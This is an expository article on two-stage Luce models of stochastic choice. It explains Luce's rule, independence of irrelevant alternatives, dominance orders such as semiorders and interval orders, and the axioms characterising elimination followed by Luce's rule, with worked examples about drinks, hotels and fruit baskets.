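# Two-stage Luce models of stochastic choice: eliminating dominated options, then choosing by Luce's rule

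## Luce's choice rule and the problem of options that are never chosen

Two-stage Luce models are mathematical models of stochastic choice, which is studied in both economics and psychology. They describe how people choose when their choices vary from one occasion to the next. In these models, a person first eliminates some of the options and then picks at random among the rest, with better options more likely to be picked. The second step comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 monograph *Individual Choice Behavior*. The first step was added later because Luce's rule alone cannot describe someone who never picks soda when wine is available but sometimes picks soda over beer.

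Theorists model choice with probabilities because people do not choose consistently. Strzalecki reports in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices when a trial is repeated, whether minutes or days later. The theory therefore starts from a *stochastic choice function*, which gives, for every menu A (any non-empty set of available options) and every option x in it, the probability p(x, A) that the person chooses x from A. Within each menu the probabilities add up to one. Three options make seven menus, but only four of these are informative, because the other three contain a single option, which is chosen with probability one.

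### Luce's rule

Under Luce's rule every option x has a fixed positive number u(x), its utility, and the person chooses it with probability equal to its share of the total utility in the menu:

p(x, A) = u(x) / Σ u(y), where the sum runs over every option y in A.

In *General Luce Model*, Echenique and Saito (2017) describe Alice, who likes wine better than beer and beer better than soda. They give no numbers, but we can assign utilities of 6 to wine, 4 to beer and 3 to soda. Under Luce's rule, she then chooses wine over beer with probability 6/10. From all three drinks, she chooses wine with probability 6/13 (about 0.46), beer with 4/13 (0.31) and soda with 3/13 (0.23). Only the ratios matter, so utilities of 60, 40 and 30 give the same probabilities. Utility is more definite here than it usually is in economics, because an option with twice the utility of another is twice as likely to be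 chosen from any menu that contains both.

The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is on the menu, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). Alice's odds of wine against beer are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Adding soda to the menu lowers the two probabilities to 6/13 and 4/13, but their ratio is still 1.5.

Luce also proved the converse, assuming that every option in every menu has a positive probability. If the set of options is finite, let X be the menu containing all of them, and set u(x) = p(x, X). By IIA, the odds of x against y in any smaller menu A are the same as in X, which are u(x)/u(y). So the probabilities in A are proportional to the utilities, and because they add up to one, the probability of x must equal u(x) divided by the total utility in A. IIA and Luce's rule are therefore equivalent, provided that no probability is zero.

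IIA also has a well-known weakness unrelated to zero probabilities. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and then a blue bus is added that differs only in color. If the commuter is equally likely to take either bus, IIA implies that all three options have probability one third, though one would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, credits this critique of IIA to Gérard Debreu in 1960 and notes that Daniel McFadden adapted Debreu's example in 1974. Adding an elimination stage does not solve the problem, because neither bus is clearly worse than the other or than the car, so all three options survive and Luce's rule applies to them as before.

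McFadden's name also belongs to the form in which most applied researchers meet Luce's rule, the multinomial logit. Write each utility as an exponential, u(x) = e^v(x), and the rule becomes

p(x, A) = e^v(x) / Σ e^v(y), with the sum again over every y in A.

In practice v(x) is usually a weighted sum of measured attributes, such as a product's price or a journey's length, with weights estimated from data. Logit is Luce's rule with utility on a logarithmic scale, so Alice's values of v are the logarithms of 6, 4 and 3, roughly 1.79, 1.39 and 1.10. The difference of about 0.41 between wine and beer is the logarithm of 1.5, the odds of her choosing wine over beer.

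Two further ideas place Luce's rule among its relatives. *Regularity* is the requirement that adding an option to a menu never raises the choice probability of an option already there. Luce's rule satisfies it, because a new option enlarges the denominator and leaves the numerator alone: soda's arrival takes wine from 0.6 down to 0.46. (General Luce models, which put an elimination stage first, need not satisfy it, as *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) points out.)

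In a *random utility model*, a person maximises a utility function drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Suppose Alice ranks wine above beer above soda on seven evenings out of ten, and soda above beer above wine on the other three. She then chooses wine with probability 0.7 when offered wine and beer. When offered all three drinks, she chooses wine with probability 0.7, soda with probability 0.3, and never beer. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, because the best option in a menu is still the best after other options are removed.

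Luce's rule is a random utility model. If we add an independent random error from the double exponential distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail) to each option's logit value v(x), and the person takes the option with the highest total, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had earlier proposed choice by the largest of several random values as a theory of judgment, and Yellott (1977) studied the link between the two theories in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

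### Where the rule breaks down

In Echenique and Saito's example, Alice usually chooses wine over beer but occasionally chooses beer. Between beer and soda, she sometimes chooses soda, although she likes beer more. Between wine and soda, she always chooses wine.

Under Luce's rule, Alice cannot sometimes choose soda over beer but never choose it over wine. If wine has utility 6, beer 4 and soda s, she chooses soda over wine with probability s/(6 + s), which is zero only if s is zero. But then her probability of choosing soda over beer, s/(4 + s), is also zero, as is her probability of choosing soda from any other menu in which something has positive utility.

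Treating the zero as a very small probability does not solve the problem. If Alice chose soda over wine one time in a thousand, s would have to be about 0.006, and she would choose soda over beer only about once in 670 times. But she actually chooses soda over beer three times in seven, which requires s to be 3, and under the rule she would then choose soda over wine one time in three. No value of s comes close to fitting both choices. Alice's choices also violate IIA, because the odds of beer against soda are 4 to 3 when only those two are available, but become infinite if adding wine stops her from ever choosing soda while she still sometimes chooses beer.

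Some random utility models can produce Alice's choices. Suppose that out of every 35 evenings, she ranks the drinks wine, beer, soda on 6; wine, soda, beer on 15; and beer, wine, soda on 14. Wine beats soda on all 35. Wine beats beer on 21, a probability of 0.6, and beer beats soda on 20, a probability of 4/7. Luce's formula and logit cannot give soda a probability of zero against wine, since e^v(x) is positive for every finite v(x).

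Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* cites work by Gandhi and colleagues observing that empirical data almost always include options that nobody chooses, whether the data cover consumer purchases, regional homicide rates or international trade flows. Zero choice frequencies are more common in finer-grained data. Analysts who want to use logit anyway have tended either to combine the unchosen products with the "outside option" of buying none of the listed products, or to replace each zero with a small positive number. Horan notes that both methods bias the estimates. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* instead drops the assumption of positive probabilities from the theory, on the ground that no data set is guaranteed to show people choosing every option from every menu.

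Luce knew of the difficulty, and the original wording of his main axiom has a separate clause for options that somebody never chooses against another. In 1956, three years before the monograph, he had also published a different theory of imperfect discrimination, the theory of semiorders. Horan compares the two. In the 1956 theory, a person cannot distinguish options whose utilities are close, and always chooses the better one when they are far apart. The theory doesn't specify what she chooses when she cannot tell the options apart. In the 1959 theory, she makes fewer errors as the inferior option gets worse, but she never stops making them, however bad it is. It is natural to combine the theories, using the 1956 theory for large differences in utility, where the 1959 theory is implausible, and the 1959 theory for small ones, where the 1956 theory is incomplete.

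### Eliminate first, then apply Luce's rule

The recipe common to all the two-stage models is a single change to Luce's formula. Write c(A) for the *first-stage set*, the options of menu A that survive elimination; at least one always does. Then

p(x, A) = u(x) / Σ u(y) if x is in c(A), with the sum over every y in c(A); and p(x, A) = 0 if x is not in c(A).

All utilities are positive, including those of options that c(A) excludes for some menus A. The formula is Luce's rule if c(A) is always the whole of A, and choice is deterministic if c(A) always contains exactly one option. Echenique and Saito call the version in which c(A) can be any non-empty part of A the *general Luce model*. Horan counts half a dozen papers from 2009 to 2018 that extend Luce's rule by adding a preliminary stage of this kind, though most restrict that stage in some way.

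The most natural structure is dominance. An option x dominates y, written x ≫ y, when the person never chooses y while x is available. Two options are *comparable* when neither dominates the other, so the person sometimes chooses each from the pair. The term can mislead, because wine and soda are not comparable in this sense even though the choice between them is the clearest. In the *two-stage Luce model*, the first-stage set consists of the options that no other option in the menu dominates.

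For Alice, wine dominates soda, and the other two pairs are comparable. With the utilities 6, 4 and 3 her choices are as follows.

| Menu | First-stage set | Two-stage Luce model | Luce's rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| wine, beer | wine, beer | wine 0.6, beer 0.4 | the same |
| beer, soda | beer, soda | beer 4/7, soda 3/7 | the same |
| wine, soda | wine | wine 1, soda 0 | wine 2/3, soda 1/3 |
| wine, beer, soda | wine, beer | wine 0.6, beer 0.4, soda 0 | wine 6/13, beer 4/13, soda 3/13 |

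Soda's utility is always 3, but it affects choices only when wine is not in the menu. Adding soda to a menu of wine and beer leaves their choice probabilities unchanged, whereas under Luce's rule it lowers both. IIA still holds in a weaker form. Whenever two options both survive elimination, their odds equal the ratio of their utilities, whatever else is in the menu.

An observer who accepts the two-stage model can infer dominance from choices between pairs. If Alice chooses x over y with probability one, x dominates y. If the probability is strictly between zero and one, the two are comparable. The formula is consistent with several explanations of why she eliminates soda. Echenique and Saito suggest that her preferences may be incomplete, so that she uses Luce's rule where she has no settled ranking. They also mention inattention to the options outside c(A). Horan leans towards deliberate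 inattention, where Alice saves effort by ignoring options that are unlikely to turn out best.

### Four kinds of order

In Alice's case, wine is comparable to beer and beer to soda, yet wine is not comparable to soda. Whether a model permits this pattern depends on the type of ordering used for dominance. The literature uses four types. In all of them, nothing dominates itself and dominance is transitive, meaning that if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. The types differ in how much else they require.

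The strictest is the *weak order*, which sorts options into tiers. For example, a traveller might consider any four-star hotel to dominate any three-star hotel, and hotels with the same number of stars to be comparable. Comparability is then transitive, because two hotels that share a tier with a third also share it with each other. Alice's drinks do not form a weak order, because beer would have to share a tier with both wine and soda, which would put wine and soda in the same tier.

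Standard consumer theory assumes weak orders, and Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, observe that this means assuming people have virtually perfect powers of discrimination. W. E. Armstrong had questioned the assumption in 1939. The best-known case against it comes from Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, and Suzuki (2010) gives the details in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. A person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. She cannot tell any cup from the next and is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers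 the first.

A *semiorder* allows for this. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that any semiorder on a finite set of options can be represented by a utility for each option and one positive threshold δ, with x dominating y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y) + δ. If the coffee drinker notices differences of more than half a cube, the first cup dominates the fifty-second and every sweeter cup, but not the fifty cups in between, and none of those dominates it. Alice's drinks also form a semiorder. The gaps in utility are 2 between wine and beer, 1 between beer and soda, and 3 between wine and soda, so a threshold of 2.5 gives her pattern.

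One can also picture a semiorder as bars of equal length along a scale, with x dominating y when x's bar lies wholly above y's. If the bars can differ in length, the result is an *interval order*. Suppose a buyer knows that the quality of one cider is between 2 and 3, a second between 5 and 6, and a third between 8 and 9, while a fourth, unlabelled bottle could be anything from 1 to 10. The third cider dominates the second and the second dominates the first, but the unlabelled bottle neither dominates nor is dominated by any of them. Bars of equal length cannot represent this, because a bar that overlaps both the top and bottom bars must span the middle bar and the gaps on either side of it, which makes it longer than the middle bar.

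A *strict partial order* (Horan's term is "pre-order") requires only transitivity. In a passage that Horan cites, Luce gave a bundle that provides less of each available good as a clear case of inferiority. Take four baskets of fruit: 9 apples and 2 pears, 8 apples and 1 pear, 2 apples and 9 pears, 1 apple and 8 pears. The first basket dominates the second, and the third dominates the fourth. In every other pair, neither basket dominates, because one has more apples and the other more pears. No set of bars can represent this. The first basket's bar would have to lie wholly above the second's, and the third's wholly above the fourth's. Suppose the second's bar ends no higher than the fourth's. Then the third's bar, being above the fourth's, is also above the second's, so the third basket would have to dominate the second, which it does not. If instead the fourth's bar ends lower, then by the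 same reasoning the first basket would have to dominate the fourth, which it does not.

Each of these orders has a formal definition, as a condition on all options w, x, y and z.

| Order | Condition, beyond nothing dominating itself |
|---|---|
| Strict partial order | if x ≫ y and y ≫ z, then x ≫ z |
| Interval order | if x ≫ w and y ≫ z, then x ≫ z or y ≫ w |
| Semiorder | the interval-order condition, and: if x ≫ y and y ≫ z, then x ≫ w or w ≫ z |
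| Weak order | if x ≫ z, then x ≫ y or y ≫ z |

Every weak order is a semiorder, every semiorder is an interval order, and every interval order is a strict partial order. The two-stage Luce model requires only a strict partial order, so it covers both the fruit baskets and the coffee. It also doesn't require the dominating option to have the higher utility. A basket could dominate another and still have the lower utility, and it would be impossible to tell from choices between those two alone.

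## The two extreme cases of arbitrary exclusion and exclusion by rank

The two-stage Luce model lies between two others. In one, a person may exclude any options from any menu. In the other, she sorts all the options into ranks and excludes everything below the best rank available. The same equation about cycles of choices characterises both models, which differ only in which cycles must satisfy it.

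### Arbitrary exclusion

The general Luce model of Echenique and Saito requires only that the first-stage set c(A) not be empty. Ahumada and Ülkü (2018), in *Luce rule with limited consideration*, analyse the same model and treat c(A) as a *consideration set*, the part of the menu the person pays attention to. Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2025), in *A stricter canon*, mention another reading, in which c(A) contains the options she finds acceptable and Luce's rule describes how she picks among them.

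Both of the original papers prove that a single axiom characterises the model. Echenique and Saito call it *Cyclical Independence*. Take options x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and menus A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ such that the person sometimes chooses x₁ and sometimes x₂ from A₁, sometimes x₂ and sometimes x₃ from A₂, and so on, until the last menu Aₙ brings her back from xₙ to x₁. The axiom requires the odds around this cycle to multiply to 1:

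[p(x₁, A₁) / p(x₂, A₁)] × [p(x₂, A₂) / p(x₃, A₂)] × … × [p(xₙ, Aₙ) / p(x₁, Aₙ)] = 1.

Every general Luce model satisfies this, because each ratio equals u(xᵢ)/u(xᵢ₊₁) and all the utilities cancel.

We can also clear the denominators and write the equation as

p(x₁, A₁) × p(x₂, A₂) × … × p(xₙ, Aₙ) = p(x₂, A₁) × p(x₃, A₂) × … × p(x₁, Aₙ).

*Cycle conditions for "Luce rationality"* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2025) describes this as giving a cycle of choices the same probability as its reverse. Suppose Alice follows Luce's rule alone, with her usual utilities of 6 for wine, 4 for beer and 3 for soda, and chooses once from each pair of drinks. She takes wine over beer, beer over soda and soda over wine with probability 6/10 × 4/7 × 3/9, or 4/35. She makes the three opposite choices with probability 4/10 × 3/7 × 6/9, which is also 4/35.

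A cycle of two options gives IIA restricted to options she sometimes chooses, which means the odds of x₁ against x₂ must be the same in A₁ as in A₂. If no probability is zero and we can observe every menu, this is enough, because we can compare every pair of options directly in the largest menu. Zero probabilities remove some of these direct comparisons, so we also need to consider longer cycles.

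Suppose, for example, that among the four fruit baskets F, G, H and K, F dominates G and H dominates K. Any three of the baskets include one of these two pairs, so a person who discards dominated baskets never chooses among more than two. If her odds are 2 to 1 for F against H, 3 to 2 for H against G, and 2 to 1 for G against K, the utility of F must be 2 × 3/2 × 2 = 6 times that of K, and she should choose F over K six times in seven. If she chose it only three times in four, no utilities would fit her behaviour, but this would be detectable only by comparing the odds around the cycle of all four baskets. She could still satisfy IIA for every pair of baskets, with the same odds in every menu from which she sometimes chooses both.

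### Building the utilities

Echenique and Saito prove the converse, that Cyclical Independence guarantees a general Luce model, by constructing the utilities from the odds. They first join any two options that the person sometimes chooses from the same menu. Two options are *linked* if a chain of these joins connects them. In the two-stage model, this is the same as a chain of comparable options, because two options that survive together in a large menu also survive as a pair. Linking divides the options into groups, with no links between groups.

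In each group, one option serves as the reference and has utility 1. For any other option x in the group, u(x) is the product of the odds along a chain from x to the reference. With basket K as the reference, G has utility 2, H has utility 3/2 × 2 = 3, and F has utility 2 × 3/2 × 2 = 6.

There may be more than one chain from x to the reference. F, for instance, is also joined to K directly. The axiom ensures that every chain gives x the same utility. Going from x to the reference along one chain and returning along another completes a cycle, so the odds multiply to 1. Returning along the second chain inverts its odds, so the product of the odds from x to the reference must be the same along both chains.

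It remains to check that these utilities give the right probabilities. Let c(A) be the set of options that the person chooses with positive probability from A, and take any x and y in it. A chain from y to the reference can go through x, so u(y)/u(x) = p(y, A)/p(x, A). Now add up this equation over every y in c(A). The probabilities on the right add up to one, which gives

Σ u(y) / u(x) = 1 / p(x, A), with the sum over every y in c(A).

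Turning both sides upside down gives Luce's formula on c(A).

The construction also shows that choices determine the ratio of any two utilities within a group but give no information about how utilities compare across groups. The person never divides her choices from one menu between members of different groups, so we could multiply all the utilities in one group by a hundred without changing any probability.

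### What the generality costs

Cyclical Independence restricts the odds among the options a person sometimes chooses, but not which options those are. Suppose she always chooses the same option from a given menu. Two different options then never both have positive probability in one menu, so every ratio in the equation compares an option with itself and equals 1. Any deterministic pattern of choice therefore satisfies the condition. For example, if someone always takes wine over beer, beer over soda and soda over wine, her choices fit a general Luce model, whatever she does when offered all three.

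The model becomes harder to refute as more choice probabilities equal zero. With three options, a stochastic choice function consists of five independent numbers, one for each pair and two for the menu of three. If the person sometimes chooses every option from every menu, the model must fit these five numbers with two utility ratios, so it imposes three independent restrictions. If she always chooses the same option from the menu of three but varies her choices from each pair, the two ratios must fit only three numbers, which leaves one restriction. If she never varies her choices from any menu, there are no numbers left to fit and no restrictions.

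Some of the patterns that fit the general Luce model are understandable. Doğan and Yıldız (2020), in *Category oriented Luce rule*, adapt a story from a 1957 book by Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner offered steak or chicken always takes the chicken. If the menu also has frog's legs, he takes them as a sign of the restaurant's quality, never orders chicken, and chooses steak and frog's legs equally often. The model fits this behavior if steak and frog's legs have equal utility and the first stage excludes steak from the menu of two and chicken from the menu of three. No account based on dominance fits it, because the diner never chooses steak when the only other option is chicken. Chicken would therefore have to dominate steak, and then he could not order steak from any menu that included chicken.

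The generality is useful because it lets one study the two stages separately. Any model in which a person eliminates some options and then applies Luce's rule with fixed utilities must satisfy Cyclical Independence, so one can test the second stage with this axiom. One can study the first stage by adding axioms about which options she excludes, because c(A) is directly observable as the set of options she chooses with positive probability. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) showed in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the argument needs little change when an observer has data on only some menus.

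### Exclusion by rank

At the other extreme, dominance is a weak order. Every option has a rank, and the person applies Luce's rule to the available options of the best rank. Suppose a traveller chooses among two four-star hotels, the Astoria (utility 3) and the Bristol (1), and two three-star hotels, the Central (2) and the Dolphin (1). If all four have rooms, she chooses the Astoria with probability 3/4 and the Bristol with probability 1/4. If only the three-star hotels have rooms, she chooses the Central with probability 2/3 and the Dolphin with probability 1/3. If only the Bristol and the Central have rooms, she always chooses the Bristol, despite its lower utility. Each rank is a separate group in the construction above, and utilities in different groups have no common scale.

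It turns out that this model is equivalent to a formula that Luce proposed in the 1950s. Write p(S, T) for the probability that the person's choice from menu T belongs to a smaller set S, and let R be a part of S. The formula is

p(R, T) = p(R, S) × p(S, T).

In words, the probability of choosing something in R from T is the probability that the choice from T falls in S, multiplied by the probability of choosing something in R when only S is available. Under Luce's rule alone, Alice chooses beer from all three drinks with probability 4/13. The formula gives the same answer, since she chooses beer or soda from all three with probability 7/13 and beer from that pair with probability 4/7, and 7/13 × 4/7 = 4/13.

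If all probabilities are positive, the formula is equivalent to Luce's rule. If we drop that assumption and still apply the formula to every menu, it is equivalent to exclusion by rank followed by Luce's rule. Per Olov Lindberg proved this in a 2012 thesis, and four economists proved it independently in a 2016 working paper. The five published the result together in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021).

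To prove one direction, assume that the person excludes by rank, and let x be an option in S. If S contains nothing from the best rank in T, then p(x, T) and p(S, T) are both zero and the formula holds. If it does, the options that survive in S are exactly the survivors of T that belong to S. For a surviving x, p(x, S) is u(x) divided by the total utility of S's survivors, and p(S, T) is that total divided by the total utility of T's survivors. Their product is u(x) divided by the total for T's survivors, which is p(x, T). For any other x in S, both sides of the formula are zero.

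To prove the other direction, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues first use the formula to determine which options survive. Suppose p(S, T) is positive. For any x in S, p(x, T) = p(x, S) × p(S, T), so x has positive probability in T exactly when it has positive probability in S. This is a version of the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a standard test of consistency in economics. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that choices satisfying it come from a weak order.

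To see why comparability must be transitive, suppose x is comparable to y, and y to z. The person must choose something from the menu {x, y, z}. If she sometimes chooses x, she must also sometimes choose y, because she sometimes chooses each from {x, y}. Likewise, she must sometimes choose z, because she sometimes chooses each of y and z from {y, z}. The same reasoning applies if we start from y or z, so all three have positive probability. She must therefore sometimes choose x and sometimes z from {x, z}, which makes them comparable.

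Let B be the set of options that survive in T. Then p(B, T) = 1, so the formula reduces to p(x, T) = p(x, B), and the excluded options don't affect the probabilities of the survivors. Everything in B has the same rank, and all probabilities are positive in menus drawn from a single rank, so Luce's original theorem gives the utilities for each rank.

In *A stricter canon*, Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues take the version of the cycle equation without fractions, which still makes sense when some probabilities are zero, and require it for every cycle. The general Luce model requires it only for cycles in which every probability is positive. They prove that the stronger requirement gives exclusion by rank. Under exclusion by rank, a cycle that passes through several ranks satisfies the equation because it ends where it began, so it must move up at some point and down at another. Each move is between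 two options in a menu, and the person never chooses the lower-ranked one from that menu. The upward move therefore puts a zero on one side of the equation and the downward move puts a zero on the other, so both products are zero.

Doğan and Yıldız (2021), in *Odds supermodularity and the Luce rule*, reach the same model from regularity rather than from IIA. The odds against x in a menu are the probability of choosing something else divided by the probability of choosing x, or infinity if x is never chosen. Their axiom, *odds supermodularity*, requires that when two menus with only x in common are merged, the odds against x are at least the sum of the odds against it in the separate menus. Regularity requires only that the odds against x not fall when the menu grows. Under Luce's rule, the odds against x are the total utility of the other options divided by u(x), so the odds in the merged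 menu exactly equal that sum.

### Ranks as the limit of logit

Exclusion by rank is compatible with random utility. The traveller's ranking of hotels could vary from trip to trip but always put both four-star hotels above both three-star ones. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the random utilities can even be independent of one another. To construct such utilities for the hotels, we can start with the random totals that produce Luce's rule in the logit model and use an increasing function to squeeze them all into the range between −1/2 and 1/2. We then add 4 to the total for each four-star hotel and 3 to the total for each three-star hotel. Squeezing preserves the order of the totals, so Luce's rule still holds within each rank. Every four-star total is above 3.5 and every three-star total is below it, so the traveller never ranks a three-star hotel above a four-star one. Every random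 utility model satisfies regularity, so exclusion by rank does too. The diner's choices violate regularity, because adding frog's legs to the menu raises his probability of choosing steak from zero to one half.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also derive the model as a limit of ordinary logit. If each hotel has the logit value (stars)/λ + log u, where λ measures the noise in the traveller's choices, her odds of choosing the Astoria over the Central are 3/2 × e^(1/λ). These odds are about 4 to 1 at λ = 1 and about 33,000 to 1 at λ = 0.1. Her odds of choosing the Astoria over the Bristol are 3 to 1 for every λ. As λ approaches zero, the probability that she chooses a lower-ranked hotel when a higher-ranked one is available goes to zero, but her choices among hotels of the same rank still vary. Based on work by Matejka and McKay, λ can also be interpreted as the difficulty of learning about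 the options. In the limit where learning takes no effort, the person always finds a best option, and her initial beliefs affect only how she chooses among equally good ones.

Conversely, any limit of Luce rules must be a case of exclusion by rank, because every Luce rule satisfies the product formula and the formula still holds in the limit. An analyst who treats zeros as very small logit probabilities is therefore assuming, perhaps without realising it, that the options fall into ranks.

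Alice's choice probabilities violate the product formula. In the two-stage model, she chooses beer from all three drinks with probability 0.4. She never chooses soda from all three, so her probability of choosing something in the pair {beer, soda} is also 0.4. She chooses beer over soda with probability 4/7, so the product formula would make her probability of choosing beer from all three 4/7 × 0.4, or about 0.23. This is too low because the formula counts soda as a competitor to beer even though wine has already eliminated it. Odds supermodularity fails for the same reason. The odds against beer are 1.5 when the alternative is wine and 0.75 when it is soda, so supermodularity requires odds of at least 2.25 when both are available, but they are still only 1.5.

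Alice's choices from pairs are enough to violate the cycle equation. The probability that she takes wine over beer, beer over soda and soda over wine is zero, because she never takes soda over wine. The probability that she makes the three opposite choices is 0.4 × 3/7 × 1, or 6/35. Cyclical Independence does not apply to this cycle because one of the choices has probability zero, so the general Luce model can describe her behavior. But it could also describe her behavior if she excluded wine from the menu of three and kept soda.

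Luce called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality" in 1977, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues regard their theorem as support for that description. But applying the formula to every menu makes comparability transitive, and Luce had argued against that transitivity in 1956 with the example of the 401 cups of coffee. His 1959 monograph allows for both the coffee drinker and Alice by applying the formula only to menus in which no option dominates another.

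## Ruling out dominated options in the two-stage Luce model

The two-stage Luce model can describe both Alice and the coffee drinker because it requires less of dominance than exclusion by rank does. It has two ingredients, a strict partial order ≫ over the options and a positive utility u(x) for each of them. From a menu A, the person keeps the options that nothing else in the menu dominates:

c(A) = {x in A : there is no y in A with y ≫ x}.

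She then chooses among these by Luce's rule.

At least one option always survives, and every discarded option is dominated by a survivor. Starting from any option in the menu, we can move to one that dominates it, if there is one, and repeat. Because dominance is transitive and no option dominates itself, we never return to an option we have left. The menu is finite, so we must eventually reach an option that nothing dominates. If the starting option was discarded, this survivor dominates it by transitivity.

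The model does not specify where dominance comes from. In William McCausland's 2009 model of consumer demand, which Horan discusses, one bundle dominates another when it contains at least as much of every good and more of at least one, as with the fruit baskets. *Assortment and Price Optimization Under the Two-Stage Luce model* (2017) represents dominance as a network of arrows from each product to the products it dominates, with no route leading back to its starting point.

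The axioms in this section do not require a dominating option to have higher utility than the option it dominates. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls a two-stage model "proper" if it always meets this condition, and treats this as the natural case.

### Three axioms about zeros

Cyclical Independence guarantees that choice from the first-stage set follows Luce's rule, but it doesn't restrict which options are in that set. To ensure that the set consists of the undominated options, Echenique and Saito add three axioms about which options have probability zero. Each axiom applies to every menu A and every option x in A.

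| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Weak Regularity | if p(x, {x, y}) = 0 for some y in A, then p(x, A) = 0 |
| Independence of Dominated Alternatives | if p(x, A) = 0, then removing x from A leaves the probability of every other option unchanged |
| Probabilistic β | if p(x, {x, y}) > 0 for every other y in A, then p(x, A) > 0 |

Under *Weak Regularity*, an option that is never chosen when y is the only alternative is never chosen from a larger menu containing y. The diner who takes frog's legs as a sign of a good restaurant violates this, because he never chooses steak when the only other dish is chicken but sometimes does when frog's legs are also on the menu. The axiom also rules out cycles of dominance. If someone always chooses wine over beer, beer over soda and soda over wine, each drink must have probability zero when all three are available, which is impossible because she has to choose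 one.

Echenique and Saito mention a stronger version that may be more natural: if a person never chooses an option from a menu, they still never choose it when other options are added. Their theorem holds with either version. Both are weaker than full regularity, which also restricts changes in positive probabilities and which some two-stage models violate.

The axiom *Independence of Dominated Alternatives* prevents an option that nobody chooses from influencing the choice among the others. Suppose Alice never chooses soda over wine or water over soda, but sometimes chooses water over wine. Offered all three, she always takes wine, since wine eliminates soda and soda eliminates water. The axiom forbids this pattern, because removing soda, which she never chose, makes her sometimes choose water.

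Echenique and Saito named *Probabilistic β* after a consistency condition of the economist Amartya Sen. It rules out the choices of someone who reads only the first two lines of any menu. Suppose the drinks are always listed in the order tea, coffee, juice, and she is equally likely to choose either of the two she reads about. She chooses juice half the time when the only alternative is tea or coffee, but never when both are available. Probabilistic β allows an option to be eliminated only if some single option beats it every time, so tea and coffee cannot eliminate juice jointly.

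None of these axioms follows from the rest. The reader of menus violates only Probabilistic β, and Alice with her water violates only Independence of Dominated Alternatives. The diner violates only Weak Regularity, if we assume that he always takes frog's legs over chicken and is equally likely to take frog's legs or steak when those are the only two dishes. The commuter who drives half the time and takes each of two buses a quarter of the time violates only Cyclical Independence, if he is equally likely to choose either option from any pair.

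In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan merges Weak Regularity and Probabilistic β into one condition, which he calls Maximization and traces to Peter Fishburn's 1978 work. Under Maximization, the person sometimes chooses x from a menu exactly when she sometimes chooses x over each other option when offered only the two. Given Maximization and Cyclical Independence, Independence of Dominated Alternatives adds only that dominance is transitive, and Horan replaces it with transitivity in his statement of the theorem.

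Independence of Dominated Alternatives also has a counterpart in the theory of attention. In a 2012 model by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues, removing an option that a person has not noticed does not change which options she notices. Choice in that model is deterministic, so an observer cannot always tell whether she overlooked an option or noticed it and rejected it. Echenique and Saito point out that this ambiguity does not arise in the two-stage Luce model, because she has a positive probability of choosing each option that survives the first stage.

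### From the axioms to the model

Echenique and Saito prove that a stochastic choice function is a two-stage Luce model if and only if it satisfies Cyclical Independence and the three axioms above.

We first check that every two-stage model satisfies the axioms. Cyclical Independence holds because the model is a general Luce model. Weak Regularity and Probabilistic β follow directly from the definition of c(A). For Independence of Dominated Alternatives, suppose the person never chooses x from A, so some y in A dominates x. Removing x could change her choices only if some option z that x dominates were no longer dominated. But if x ≫ z, then y ≫ z by transitivity, so z is still dominated. The same options therefore survive, with the same probabilities.

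For the converse, we assume the four axioms and say that x dominates y, written x ≫ y, if x and y are different options and p(y, {x, y}) = 0. Two options cannot dominate each other, because the person must choose one of them. The proof has four steps.

1. Dominance is transitive. Suppose x ≫ y and y ≫ z, and consider the menu {x, y, z}. Weak Regularity gives y a probability of zero because x is available, and gives z a probability of zero because y is available. By Independence of Dominated Alternatives, removing y leaves the probability of z unchanged. So p(z, {x, z}) = 0, which means that x ≫ z.
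2. The person never chooses a dominated option. If some y in A dominates x, then p(x, {x, y}) = 0, and Weak Regularity gives p(x, A) = 0.
3. The person sometimes chooses every undominated option. If nothing in A dominates x, then p(x, {x, y}) > 0 for every other y in A, and Probabilistic β gives p(x, A) > 0.
4. Luce's rule holds among the survivors. By the second and third steps, the options with positive probability in A are exactly the undominated ones. Cyclical Independence then provides the utilities, through the construction that multiplies odds along chains of options.

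### Luce's original axiom

Horan arrived at the same class of models from Luce's 1959 monograph in *Threshold Luce Rules*, which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published as *Stochastic semi-orders* (2021). He starts with Luce's original *Choice Axiom*, which has two clauses. Let T be a menu, S a menu contained in T, and R a smaller menu contained in S.

- If no option in T dominates another, then p(R, T) = p(R, S) × p(S, T).
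- If T contains an option x that the person never chooses over some other option in T, then p(R, T) = p(R without x, T without x).

The first clause is the product formula, restricted to menus without dominance. Under the second clause, which covers all other menus, deleting a dominated option doesn't change the probabilities of choosing the remaining options. The second clause applies when Alice can choose from all three drinks, because she never chooses soda over wine. Her probability of choosing beer is therefore the same as when only wine and beer are available, which is 0.4, as in the two-stage model.

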